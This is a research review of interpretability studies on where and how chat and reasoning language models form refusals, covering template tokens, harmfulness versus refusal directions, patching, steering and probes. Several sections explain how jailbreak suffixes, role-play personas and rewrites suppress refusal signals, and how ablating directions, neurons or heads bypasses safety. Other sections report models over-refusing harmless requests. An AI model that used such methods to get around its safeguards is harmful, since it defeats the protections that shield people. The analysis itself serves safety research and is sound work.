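Leong and colleagues suggest that models which look safer, like Llama 3 8B, may just depend more on shortcuts. The comparison with jailbreaks only weakly supports this, because someone typing a message can't replace value states, and a model can resist text attacks while having no resistance to changes in its activations. Ablating the refusal direction had already shown this for Llama 3 8B. TempPatch shows that intervening at a handful of positions can also have a large effect.

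Leong and colleagues don't report two control experiments that would make the result easier to interpret. One would apply the same replacement at the user's words during generation and compare the two rates. The other would take the template states from a different harmful request instead of a harmless one. If the model still refused, the content of the states must matter. Otherwise, mixing in states from any other prompt may be enough to disturb the model.

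After a harmful request unrelated to mathematics, the patched Llama 3 8B opened with "A simple math problem!" but then followed the user's actual words and answered the harmful request. Leong and colleagues think the opening leaked from the harmless request that supplied the patched states. If so, the template tokens carry the topic of the request as well as its harmfulness, and the model uses them to determine how a reply begins. This looks more like a general role in starting a reply than a mechanism specific to safety, although a single example can't settle it.

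### Failed and successful attacks

If the information behind refusal collects at the template tokens, a successful attack should change the activations there. To test this in Llama 3 8B, Leong and colleagues built a difference-in-means probe for each of the five template positions in every layer. They built the probes from plain harmful and harmless requests and set each threshold halfway between the averages for the two groups. They then applied the probes to prompts from the suffix attack and the rewriting attack, grouped by whether the attack had succeeded. The harmful rate is the share of prompts whose activation falls on the harmful side of the threshold.

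Successful attacks lowered the harmful rate at all five template positions. When an attack failed, the harmful rate from the word "assistant" onward was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near the rate for ordinary harmful requests. The rate at those positions rose only modestly when an attack succeeded.

The separation in the last layers at the last token is weak evidence, because the researchers sorted the prompts by outcome and the model is about to write its first word there. The separation in the middle layers and at earlier template tokens is more informative, but it is still a correlation. The rewriting attack may also make the wording milder than the original request, so a lower harmfulness reading could be partly correct.

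Suffix attacks are easier to interpret because the request doesn't change. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), optimized suffixes dominate what reaches the final template tokens and suppress the request's contribution. But because these models use causal attention, a suffix can't alter activations at the request's tokens, so whatever the model computed there remains even when the attack succeeds.

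Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, built a jailbreak detector on this fact. It reads middle-layer activations across the whole prompt. They didn't deliberately include any of the attacks they tested in its training data. They compared it with a difference-in-means direction read only at the last token, setting both thresholds so that 10% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests would trigger a false alarm. In Qwen2.5 7B, the detector flagged 88.3% of harmful requests with an optimized suffix. The single direction flagged 50.4% of plain harmful requests and none of those with a suffix. The detector is also much more flexible than a single direction, so its advantage doesn't come only from reading more positions. Still, the drop from 50.4% to zero fits the finding that successful attacks suppress the signal near the end of the prompt.

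### An earlier peak in the user's message

The same work contains the main challenge to template anchoring. Hu and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from harmful to harmless. They ran a model on a question about making a bomb and the same question about making a cake, then copied the residual stream at one token, over three neighbouring layers, from the bomb run into the cake run. If the model now refused the cake question, the copied activations were enough to cause refusal. They counted only complete refusals, because after some patches the model began with "I'm" but continued with "happy" instead of refusing.

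In Qwen2.5 3B, patching the harmful word itself worked from the early layers on, as expected, because it amounts to changing the question. Among the other positions, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the next token, the question mark. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last template token. The average over 40 pairs of prompts showed the same early peak, and patching worked best in deeper layers at later tokens.

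A larger test with 160 pairs compared the token right after the harmful word with the last template token. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying the activations at the token after the harmful word over three layers caused refusal in more than 60% of cases at its best layer, compared with about 30% for the last template token. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model forms the refusal mid-sentence and that the end of the prompt holds a weaker version of it.

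This doesn't necessarily contradict Leong and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. When Hu and colleagues copy the activation at the question mark, every later token can pick up the change, including all the template tokens. A patch at the last template token can act only through that token and the remaining layers. An early patch can have a large effect because the template tokens pass it on. Leong and colleagues changed only what the last token reads directly.

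The two studies also compared different token positions. Hu and colleagues tested the last template token, which Leong and colleagues had left out when they compared regions. In their own residual-stream patches, Leong and colleagues likewise found the strongest effects before the last position, mostly in the middle layers. Neither result suggests that refusal starts at the double newline.

The wider patches don't settle the question either. When Hu and colleagues copied six tokens at once, the group ending at the last template token did slightly better than the group around the token after the harmful word. They attribute this to overlap, since in short prompts the six tokens reach back into the user's message. But in Llama 3.2, six tokens cover all five template tokens and only the last token of the message, so the gain could equally come from the template tokens in the middle. Copying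 just the five template tokens would separate the two explanations. The token after the harmful word can also belong to the template, because when a message ends with that word and no punctuation, the next token is the end-of-turn marker.

A small experiment by Leong and colleagues suggests a way to combine the findings. They gave Gemma 2 2B a harmful and a harmless prompt that both ended with a quotation mark. In the middle layers, the activation at the quotation mark strongly affected refusal, much like the activations at the template tokens after it. They describe the mark as an extension of the template region and cite work in which models store information about a text at its punctuation.

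Models may gather information about a request at whatever tokens follow its important words and have little meaning of their own, such as the question mark in Hu and colleagues' example. The template tokens would then matter because they always come next, not because safety training attached refusal to them. This explanation has only thin support, from one case study in a 2-billion-parameter model, but it accounts for the evidence at least as well as a shortcut specific to the template does.

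### How far the result extends

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal weakens without the post-instruction tokens, and they consider this support for template anchoring. Their finding is independent evidence that the tokens matter, but neither they nor Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison between regions.

All six models in the original comparison date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 9 billion parameters. Leong and colleagues don't claim that every chat model has the problem. They suggest that some training methods, such as including examples of attacks, may reduce it, and that it may depend on a model's size. Hu and colleagues did their tracing on models of 3 billion parameters from the same period, so their results can't show whether the pattern changes with size.

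Steering at the end of the user's instruction has a weaker effect on refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), it reversed refusal by at most 39% when the chain of thought was held fixed, significantly less than in ordinary chat models. In a reasoning model, a long chain of thought separates those template tokens from the first word of the answer.

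## Is harmfulness judged at the template tokens, or only turned into a refusal there?

Zhao and colleagues argue that chat models judge whether a request is harmful before the template begins, and that the template tokens turn that judgment into a refusal. In the three models they studied, the activation at the last token of the user's message (t_inst) mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the activation at the last template token (t_post-inst) mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. The evidence that these are separate signals is fairly good, but the evidence that the harmfulness signal feeds the refusal signal is weaker. Newer studies find that the two are more clearly separated in some models and layers than in others.

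### Requests that break the link between harm and refusal

Models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so comparing the two sets can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

| Exception | If activations group by harmfulness | If activations group by refusal |
|---|---|---|
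| Harmful request, answered | Close to refused harmful requests | Close to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Close to answered harmless requests | Close to refused harmful requests |

The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to explain how to "strangle options", an ordinary trading strategy. Many of the answered harmful requests came from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harmful request, including some that models often answer.

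For each exception, Zhao and colleagues computed a clustering score:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

Here h is the activation for the exception, and both means come from other requests at the same token and layer. If h has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the first mean and 0.5 to the second, s is 0.2, which puts the request in the refused harmful group. A negative s puts it in the answered harmless group.

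At t_inst, the exceptions grouped mostly by harmfulness in all three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). At t_post-inst, they grouped by refusal, which is unsurprising in the final layers. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2 this grouping began in early layers, whereas in Llama 2 it appeared only in later ones.

They also ran the test at the two tokens before t_inst and at every template token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. t_inst was the only position where both kinds of exception fell on the side that harmfulness predicts in all three models. This is the paper's best evidence that the judgment of harm is clearest before the template starts.

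The comparison between positions has a flaw, though. The appendix indicates that Zhao and colleagues looked for answered harmful requests separately for each position. They found more for t_inst, because models answer more harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing. The requests used at t_inst may therefore have been more blatantly harmful than those used at t_post-inst, which would make them look more harmful at any token. The refused harmless requests don't seem to have this problem, and they show the same reversal.

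Zero is also a convenient threshold, not a measured one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may overlap and that the true boundary could be elsewhere. Their plots show average scores, so a positive average can hide a minority of requests with negative scores.

Averaging the score over all layers gives each request one number for harmfulness at t_inst and one for refusal at t_post-inst. In Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had negative harmfulness scores. Many, but not all, of the harmful requests it answered had positive ones. The model may have failed to detect the harm in some of these answered requests, and detected it in others without refusing.

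### Harmfulness or alarming words?

A simpler explanation for the t_inst result is that the activation reflects telltale words in harmful requests. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* tested harmfulness probes at many points in the training of OLMo, an open model. The probes scored about 0.9 or more (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. A few distinctive words were probably enough to separate harmful from harmless requests.

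Results on XSTest partly address this objection. Its questions use words like "kill" and "strangle", but at t_inst the ones the model refused still grouped with harmless requests. The activation there must reflect more than the presence of such words, although the two sets could differ in other vocabulary.

The harmfulness direction also varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues extracted both directions separately for each category. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained probes on 55 categories in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' average accuracy fell from 0.89 on test prompts to 0.60 on prompts from a different distribution. Some drop was likely with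 only ten prompts per category, but a single harmfulness direction is still a rough summary of what the model represents.

### Steering with each direction

Zhao and colleagues computed both directions as differences in means, the harmfulness direction at t_inst and the refusal direction at t_post-inst. They used mostly the same requests for both, so the main difference is the token position. The names "harmfulness" and "refusal" depend on the clustering results and on what each direction does when added to the model's activations.

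Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the tokens of harmless requests, one layer at a time. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at layer 9, its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100% at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. They suggest that models use the harmfulness signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that it isn't always enough.

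These results fit the two-stage account, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the harmfulness direction contains some of the refusal direction. As evidence against the simpler explanation, Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.57 for activations from refused requests and −0.14 for those from answered requests.

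Low similarity between directions from different tokens is weak evidence, however, because a model can encode the same property differently at different tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 to a refusal direction from later in the sequence, but 0.977 to one from the same token. The 0.977 is almost guaranteed because those two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, but the gap shows how much the choice of token can matter.

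The choice of layer matters too. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, the strongest steering came from layers 9 and 11, near where the directions are most alike. Part of the 94% may therefore come from a component that the directions share rather than from the model judging harmless requests to be harmful.

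### A task where "No" means harmless

Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce opposite replies. In their reply-inversion task, the prompt gives a request and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A request about turning off the lights should get "No". The table shows the main results in Qwen2.

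| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract the refusal direction | Tends toward "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

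Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", although the same direction can make a model refuse in an ordinary chat. Both effects make sense if the direction changes how harmful the model judges the request to be. If it worked by making refusal words more likely, adding it would have reinforced "No".

The most informative result for the refusal direction is in the fourth row, where subtracting the direction shifts the answer toward "Certainly". If the direction encoded harmfulness, subtracting it would make a harmless request seem even more harmless, and the answer would stay "No". The shift suggests that the direction affects whether the reply sounds like a refusal, not how the model judges the request.

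However, Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions to different parts of the prompt. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the inversion question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to the whole prompt, including the post-instruction tokens. At the last of those tokens, it could directly influence the first word of the reply, which the harmfulness direction could not do. This difference in location may partly explain the opposite answers.

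They suggest that the refusal direction fails at the user's words because models process refusal only after certain tokens, especially the post-instruction ones. This explanation would support the two-stage account, but it is an interpretation of a null result.

In a better-matched comparison in an appendix, Zhao and colleagues took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several positions, including the template tokens, and added each one to the tokens before the inversion question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from t_inst was best at changing "No" to "Certainly". If the main judgment of harm formed at the template tokens, a direction from one of those tokens should have done at least as well. But the t_inst direction may have worked better because it came from the user's message and was added to the user's message.

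The effect also varied by category of harm. For harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's own direction produced "No" in 100% of cases at the best layer. The rate was also 100% for adult content, but only 32% for political campaigning, and it averaged 52% across all categories. If these directions only made the word "No" more likely, the topic shouldn't matter so much.

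Zhao and colleagues found similar results with other wordings of the question. They adapted the wording to each model because small models sometimes answered the original request instead. Attempts to repeat the result in newer models have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of the judgments in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a repeat of the Llama test that added a random direction of the same strength as a control, the harm direction flipped no judgments and moved the answers toward "safe". The causal evidence therefore looks more reliable for Qwen than for Llama 3.1.

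### How separate are the signals in newer models?

The answer varies between model families, and sometimes within one paper. Chua and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 between the two directions in most layers of Qwen2.5 7B. But in a comparison of five families, they list Qwen and Mistral as having the most entangled directions and Llama and Gemma as having the cleanest separation. These claims are hard to reconcile, so the Qwen result is weak evidence either way.

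*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. Harmful and harmless prompts differed most clearly in layer 9, but only modestly. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This change grew in size from 13.7 in layer 11 to 81.7 in layer 18. Activations in transformers often grow with depth, so the growth alone doesn't show that refusal comes later, but the difference in direction does support the view that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

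The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 of that model faded before the output. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) likewise found that strengthening a harm-recognition direction, even to very high levels, made a model interpret ambiguous prompts as toxic but not refuse more often. Both results look more like the weak steering in Llama 2 and Qwen2 than the 94% result in Llama 3. A harmfulness signal can be present without causing a refusal, so something else must determine when the model acts on it.

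Another test is to remove the refusal direction. If judgment and refusal use separate signals, the model should still be able to tell right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tried this on questions of moral judgment, which are broader than harmfulness. Accuracy barely changed in OLMo-3 7B, from 75% to 73%, but fell from 75% to 60% in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing random directions had almost no effect. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem to share part of their mechanism in Llama 3.1.

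Refusal signals may also carry more than a decision to refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into components for different kinds of prompt. Removing 250 features tied to one component cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusal of questions about the model itself at 100%. Removing 250 features tied to another component cut refusal of those questions to 35%, as measured by phrase matching, and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Scoring by a judge model showed that the second removal mostly turned formal refusals into polite deflections. At least in this model, part of the refusal signal depends on why the model refuses.

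Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but that refusals of harmless requests have directions that depend on the task. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the early layers on. This complicates the clustering result, because the clustering score measures only which of two averages an activation is closer to. A wrongly refused question can be closer to the refused harmful requests at t_post-inst and still carry information that distinguishes it from them.

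### Which signal do jailbreaks suppress?

Researchers can measure the two signals separately to test whether a jailbreak hides a request's harmfulness from the model or only stops the refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak: optimized suffixes, adversarial prompt templates that wrap the request in a fixed scenario such as a role-play, and persuasive rewrites that present the request as reasonable. The suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. The persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harmfulness score below zero as well.

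This suggests that some jailbreaks work even though the model represents the request as harmful. The harmfulness score can also be used as a detector, which Zhao and colleagues call Latent Guard. But a low score for a persuasively rewritten request may be partly correct, if the new version asks for something milder.

Chua and colleagues tested three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table gives the readings near the end of the prompt, at layer 27 in Llama 3.1 8B and in the late layers of Qwen2.5 7B.

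| Attack | Harmfulness, Llama | Refusal, Llama | Both signals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Active | Suppressed | Moderate to high |
| Repeated rewriting | Negative | Active | Moderate to high |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Close to harmless prompts |

The persona result in Llama is consistent with Zhao and colleagues. The rewriting result is harder to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active at the last template token. Either the direction misses part of what determines refusal, or the signal was too weak to cause a refusal. In Qwen, the persona attack left both signals at least moderately active, so the type of attack alone doesn't predict which signal will fall.

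Chua and colleagues also extracted new harmfulness and refusal directions from the reply itself, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals were strong again once the model was writing the harmful answer. Under the code attack, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless replies. A model with a low reading at the end of the prompt may therefore still recognize the harm, but only after it has started to answer.

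*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) supports treating the production of harmful text as an ability separate from refusal. Pruning the weights that models use to produce harmful text left refusal intact, and impairing refusal left the production of harmful text intact. These results don't show whether judging harmfulness is also separate from refusing.

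### What the template probe detects

Leong and colleagues call their probe at the template tokens a harmfulness probe, but it compares plain harmful and harmless requests, so it may detect refusal instead. The clustering results suggest that it mostly detects refusal at the last template token.

This changes how to interpret their finding that successful attacks lower the probe's reading. An attack succeeds when the model doesn't refuse, so a refusal probe would show the same drop. The result is good evidence that successful attacks change the activations at the template tokens, but it can't show that they make the model judge the request harmless. Running the probe on harmless XSTest questions that the model refuses would help, because a harmfulness probe should give low readings on them and a refusal probe should give high ones.

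Their patching experiments don't depend on what the probe detects. Template anchoring is also compatible with the two-stage account, because the model could detect that a request is harmful by the end of the user's message, form a refusal at the template tokens, and then rely heavily on those tokens for its first word.

The earlier peak that Hu and colleagues found could reflect a refusal formed mid-sentence, or the activation just after the harmful word could represent harmfulness, which the later tokens then turn into a refusal. Their patch copied the whole activation, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

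Template tokens can hold a moral judgment when the reply calls for one. Reblitz-Richardson asked models to approve or disapprove of an action and found a direction for the verdict at the template token just before the assistant header. In OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine similarities of 0.10 and 0.08). In Qwen2.5 7B the similarity was 0.32, close to what the test could have produced by chance. Both directions come from the same token, so position can't explain the difference between them. But the models had been asked for a verdict, so the result doesn't show that they make a moral judgment at that token when they simply refuse a request.

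### Does one signal feed the other?

The clustering, steering and reply-inversion experiments show that the harmfulness and refusal signals can vary separately, but none of them traces how harmfulness at t_inst leads to refusal at t_post-inst. Zhao and colleagues leave that link to future work, including how the last template token attends to t_inst.

Reblitz-Richardson comes closest to testing this, using pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as hiding an employer's money and keeping honest records of it. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests at the template token before the assistant header and measured the shift along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson then limited the swap to chosen directions to see how much of the full shift each reproduced. One was the harm direction from the end of the user's message, and the others came from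 a broader set of moral directions built from stories and everyday judgments about right and wrong.

| Model | Harm direction alone | Broader moral directions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 |

In all three models, information along the harm direction reached the template token and moved the refusal signal, as the two-stage account predicts. But it accounted for only a third of the effect in OLMo-3, and in Llama 3.1 the broader moral directions accounted for much more. The refusal signal at the template tokens therefore seems to depend on more than the harmfulness reading at t_inst.

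The samples were small (42 pairs in OLMo-3 and 19 in Qwen2.5), and Reblitz-Richardson considers the Qwen result indeterminate. The measurements are also of a direction inside the model, not of whether it refused. OLMo-3 is an odd model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a related test.

Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that harmfulness can be separated from refusal, and say that models may also encode the two in mixed ways. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and did not test larger ones.

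## Why does refusal gather at these tokens, and does it in reasoning models?

There are three main explanations for why refusal gathers at the template tokens. Safety training may mostly change the first words of a reply, which the model predicts from the last template token. Models may collect information at any boundary in a text, whatever the information is about. Or chat training may give the template tokens a role of their own. The first two explanations have some evidence and could both be true, while the third has less evidence.

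Reasoning models are a useful test because they have fixed tokens in two places, before the chain of thought and after it. In several of these models, the refusal signal changes sharply at the end of the thinking. But whether the model will refuse is often predictable as soon as the thinking starts.

### Safety training mostly changes the first words

Qi and colleagues (2024), cited in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), reported that safety training mainly changes the probabilities a chat model gives to its first few output tokens. Researchers call such alignment shallow.

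The way models learn suggests why this might happen. Developers can teach refusal by fine-tuning a model on example refusals, which lowers a loss that adds up how badly the model predicted each token:

loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − …

Suppose that after a harmful request, a model not yet trained to refuse gives "I" a probability of 0.02, but gives "help" a probability of 0.5 once "I cannot" is in place. With natural logarithms, "I" adds 3.9 to the loss and "help" adds only 0.7. The model already predicts well how a sentence that starts with "I cannot" continues, so training mostly has to change when it starts one.

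The model predicts the first token of its reply at the end of the template, which is the same in every training example, while user messages end in many different ways. This makes the template positions a convenient place for training to install a refusal. Refusal doesn't have to form there, because attention also connects the user's words to the last token, and training can change what the model computes at those words.

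This account explains the last template token better than it explains the other template tokens. Leong and colleagues left that token out when they compared regions, and the rest of the template still mattered more than the user's words.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the stock phrase at the start of a refusal affects what a model learns. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The harmful requests stayed the same, but the responses had the refusal phrase first, in the middle, at the end, or not at all, or consisted only of the phrase. The table shows how often two of the models then answered harmless questions that contain alarming words (XSTest) and harmful requests (AdvBench).

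| Training responses | Harmless, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless, Mistral 7B | Harmful, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase first, then explanation | 39% | 49% | 2% | 1% |
| Phrase in the middle | 58% | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Phrase at the end | 60% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Phrase only | 48% | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 2% | 4% |

Opening with the phrase made both models refuse harmless questions most often. Dropping it reduced these refusals the most but made the models slightly less safe. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral.

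Kim and Kim conclude that training on stock phrases makes models react to superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography. This fits shallow alignment, since a model can meet its training objective with a crude rule for when to produce one familiar opening. But the content of the explanations also matters, since Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions when the explanations named the specific harm and 66% when they were generic.

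The experiment probably didn't move the decision away from the start of the reply. The model trained only on explanations began with "It is highly illegal and dangerous" when asked how to blow up a house, and with "Blowing up a balloon can be a fun and easy activity" when asked about a balloon. The model still had to tell the two requests apart before its first word. Researchers would have to compare activations at the template tokens across the differently trained models to learn whether the refusal signal itself had moved.

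### Gathering information at boundaries

The second explanation, unrelated to safety, is that models may collect information at whatever token ends a sentence or turn. The quotation mark that affected refusal in Gemma 2 2B suggested this.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, trained probes to detect harmfulness from what each attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. They tested six points in the output of six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests at every point, but they did better at boundaries (the start of the model's turn, of the thinking and of the answer) than in the middle of the thinking. Weng and colleagues suggest that tokens in the thinking have to represent a lot of other content, which dilutes the signal.

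Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar pattern within the prompt. For four reasoning models, they trained probes at 20 points in the prompt to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The predictions were weak for most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. They excluded the template tokens from this measurement, so the jump seems to come at the end of the user's message, which would mean that refusal starts to gather before the template.

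Part of this jump may have a simpler explanation. Ri and colleagues used final-layer activations, which mostly serve to predict the next token. In the middle of a user's sentence, the next token has little to do with refusal, so a final-layer probe may miss information that earlier layers hold. Neither study tested properties unrelated to safety, such as a message's language or topic. If boundaries also held the clearest information about those, that would be better evidence of a general tendency.

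### What chat training adds to a base model

Comparing base models with their chat versions can show what a model had learned before safety training. Arditi and colleagues had found that harmful instructions activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models, even with a newline in place of the template. Weng and colleagues made a broader comparison of 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

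Chat training didn't make harmfulness easier to read. On average across layers, the probes did no better in the chat models than in the base models. What changed was how strongly the network favoured words of refusal. To measure this, Weng and colleagues converted activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token and calculated

refusal evidence = log(P(refusal words) / P(compliance words))

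They recorded how much each attention or MLP layer changed this number, then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. They call the difference refusal writing. If an MLP raises refusal evidence by an average of 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, its refusal writing score is 2.

After chat training, the MLPs' total contribution to refusal evidence rose in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, while attention's rose in only 12. Some MLPs raised refusal evidence and others lowered it, with the decreases adding up to 78% of the increases in base models but 32% in chat models. The MLPs also became more selective, favouring refusal words over comparable sets of other words by a ratio of 1.10 in base models and 4.20 in chat models.

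Weng and colleagues measured the chat models at the end of the template but the base models at the last token of the plain input, so the models differed in input format as well as training. When they gave both models in six pairs the same input and measured at the same position, MLP writing still increased in all six, so the increase doesn't come only from the template.

Their finding that refusal writing happens mostly in late layers is less certain. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 64% in chat models, but the pattern across layers varied between models in the matched test. The measure also suits late layers best, because activations there most closely represent the next word. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used a related technique and found that refusal built up gradually through the layers, whereas the model's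 choice in a multiple-choice question appeared abruptly in the middle layers.

In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report that units linked to refusal respond to harmful words in three of four base models, and at post-instruction tokens after chat training. However, they selected those units by their behaviour at the post-instruction tokens.

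These comparisons suggest that pretraining teaches a model to recognize harmful requests, and that chat training connects that recognition to refusal. They are weaker evidence that chat training creates signals specific to the template. To test that, researchers could choose units without looking at the template tokens, then check whether chat training makes those units more active at these tokens than at other boundaries.

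### Which parts of the network carry refusal?

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, took two pairs of models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one without, and copied some of the safe model's weights into the other. They tested these hybrids on 30 harmful requests that the safe model refused and the other answered. The table shows how many the hybrids refused.

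| Test set | Qwen-based pair, attention copied | Qwen-based pair, MLPs copied | Llama-based pair, attention copied | Llama-based pair, MLPs copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying the attention weights in every test. In the Qwen-based pair, it also made the model overcautious. The model refused 11 of 30 harmless requests, compared with none when the attention weights were copied. Size may explain part of the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs have about four times as many weights as the attention layers, so copying them replaces much more of the model.

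Zong and colleagues then searched for the most useful group of four MLP layers. Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches, in models with 28 and 32 layers. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal direction came from layer 12 and harmfulness steering had its strongest effect at layer 9, so the three methods give roughly the same depth. Adding more of the safe model's layers sometimes reduced refusal, which suggests that the layers depend on one another.

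This doesn't necessarily conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that late layers write the refusal, since the middle layers could determine whether to refuse while later layers turn the decision into words. Copying an MLP's weights also can't show at which token a refusal forms, because an MLP applies the same weights to every token separately.

Weng and colleagues tested how the MLPs depend on attention by changing the output of early attention layers, which shifted the refusal evidence at the end of the network. Restoring the later MLPs' original output removed much of this shift, substantially more than restoring later attention did. This supports the idea that attention gathers evidence of harm and MLPs convert it into a refusal, though the conversion may not be specific to the template.

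### What happens when the thinking ends?

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a closing marker and sometimes a few other fixed tokens, then writes its answer. If the last fixed tokens before an answer matter for refusal, the refusal signal should change around these tokens.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found such a change in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. Leong was also lead author of the paper that proposed the template-anchoring hypothesis. The team trained a probe to distinguish refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, using the final-layer activation at the last token before the answer. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking.

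In reasoning models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose during the thinking and stayed about as high as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly at the closing tokens, a pattern called the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 thinking models, had little or no cliff, and in some of them the score rose at the end.

The drop is unsurprising because the model is about to start a compliant answer. Yin and colleagues interpret the high score before the drop as an intention to refuse that the model then suppresses. But the probe learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at a single position, so at other positions its score may reflect the harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

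Yin and colleagues also traced the drop to certain attention heads that suppress refusal at the closing tokens. Two of the weaker models originally complied with about 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench requests. Disabling 3% of heads cut harmful compliance to below 10%. This is causal evidence that the heads affect refusal, but the intervention disabled them throughout the sequence, not only at the closing tokens. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling many heads can ruin the model's output, and that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing head.

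The content of the thinking matters as well as the closing tokens. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short and inserted the same closing marker, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often, so the marker can't be the whole cause.

Weng and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction in their six Qwen models. The MLPs wrote refusal weakly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the thinking, but their refusal writing jumped to a median of 16.76 at the token just before the answer. The measure is logarithmic, so the MLPs raised the odds of refusal words over compliance words about 19 million times more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. With thinking turned off, the median was 13.94.

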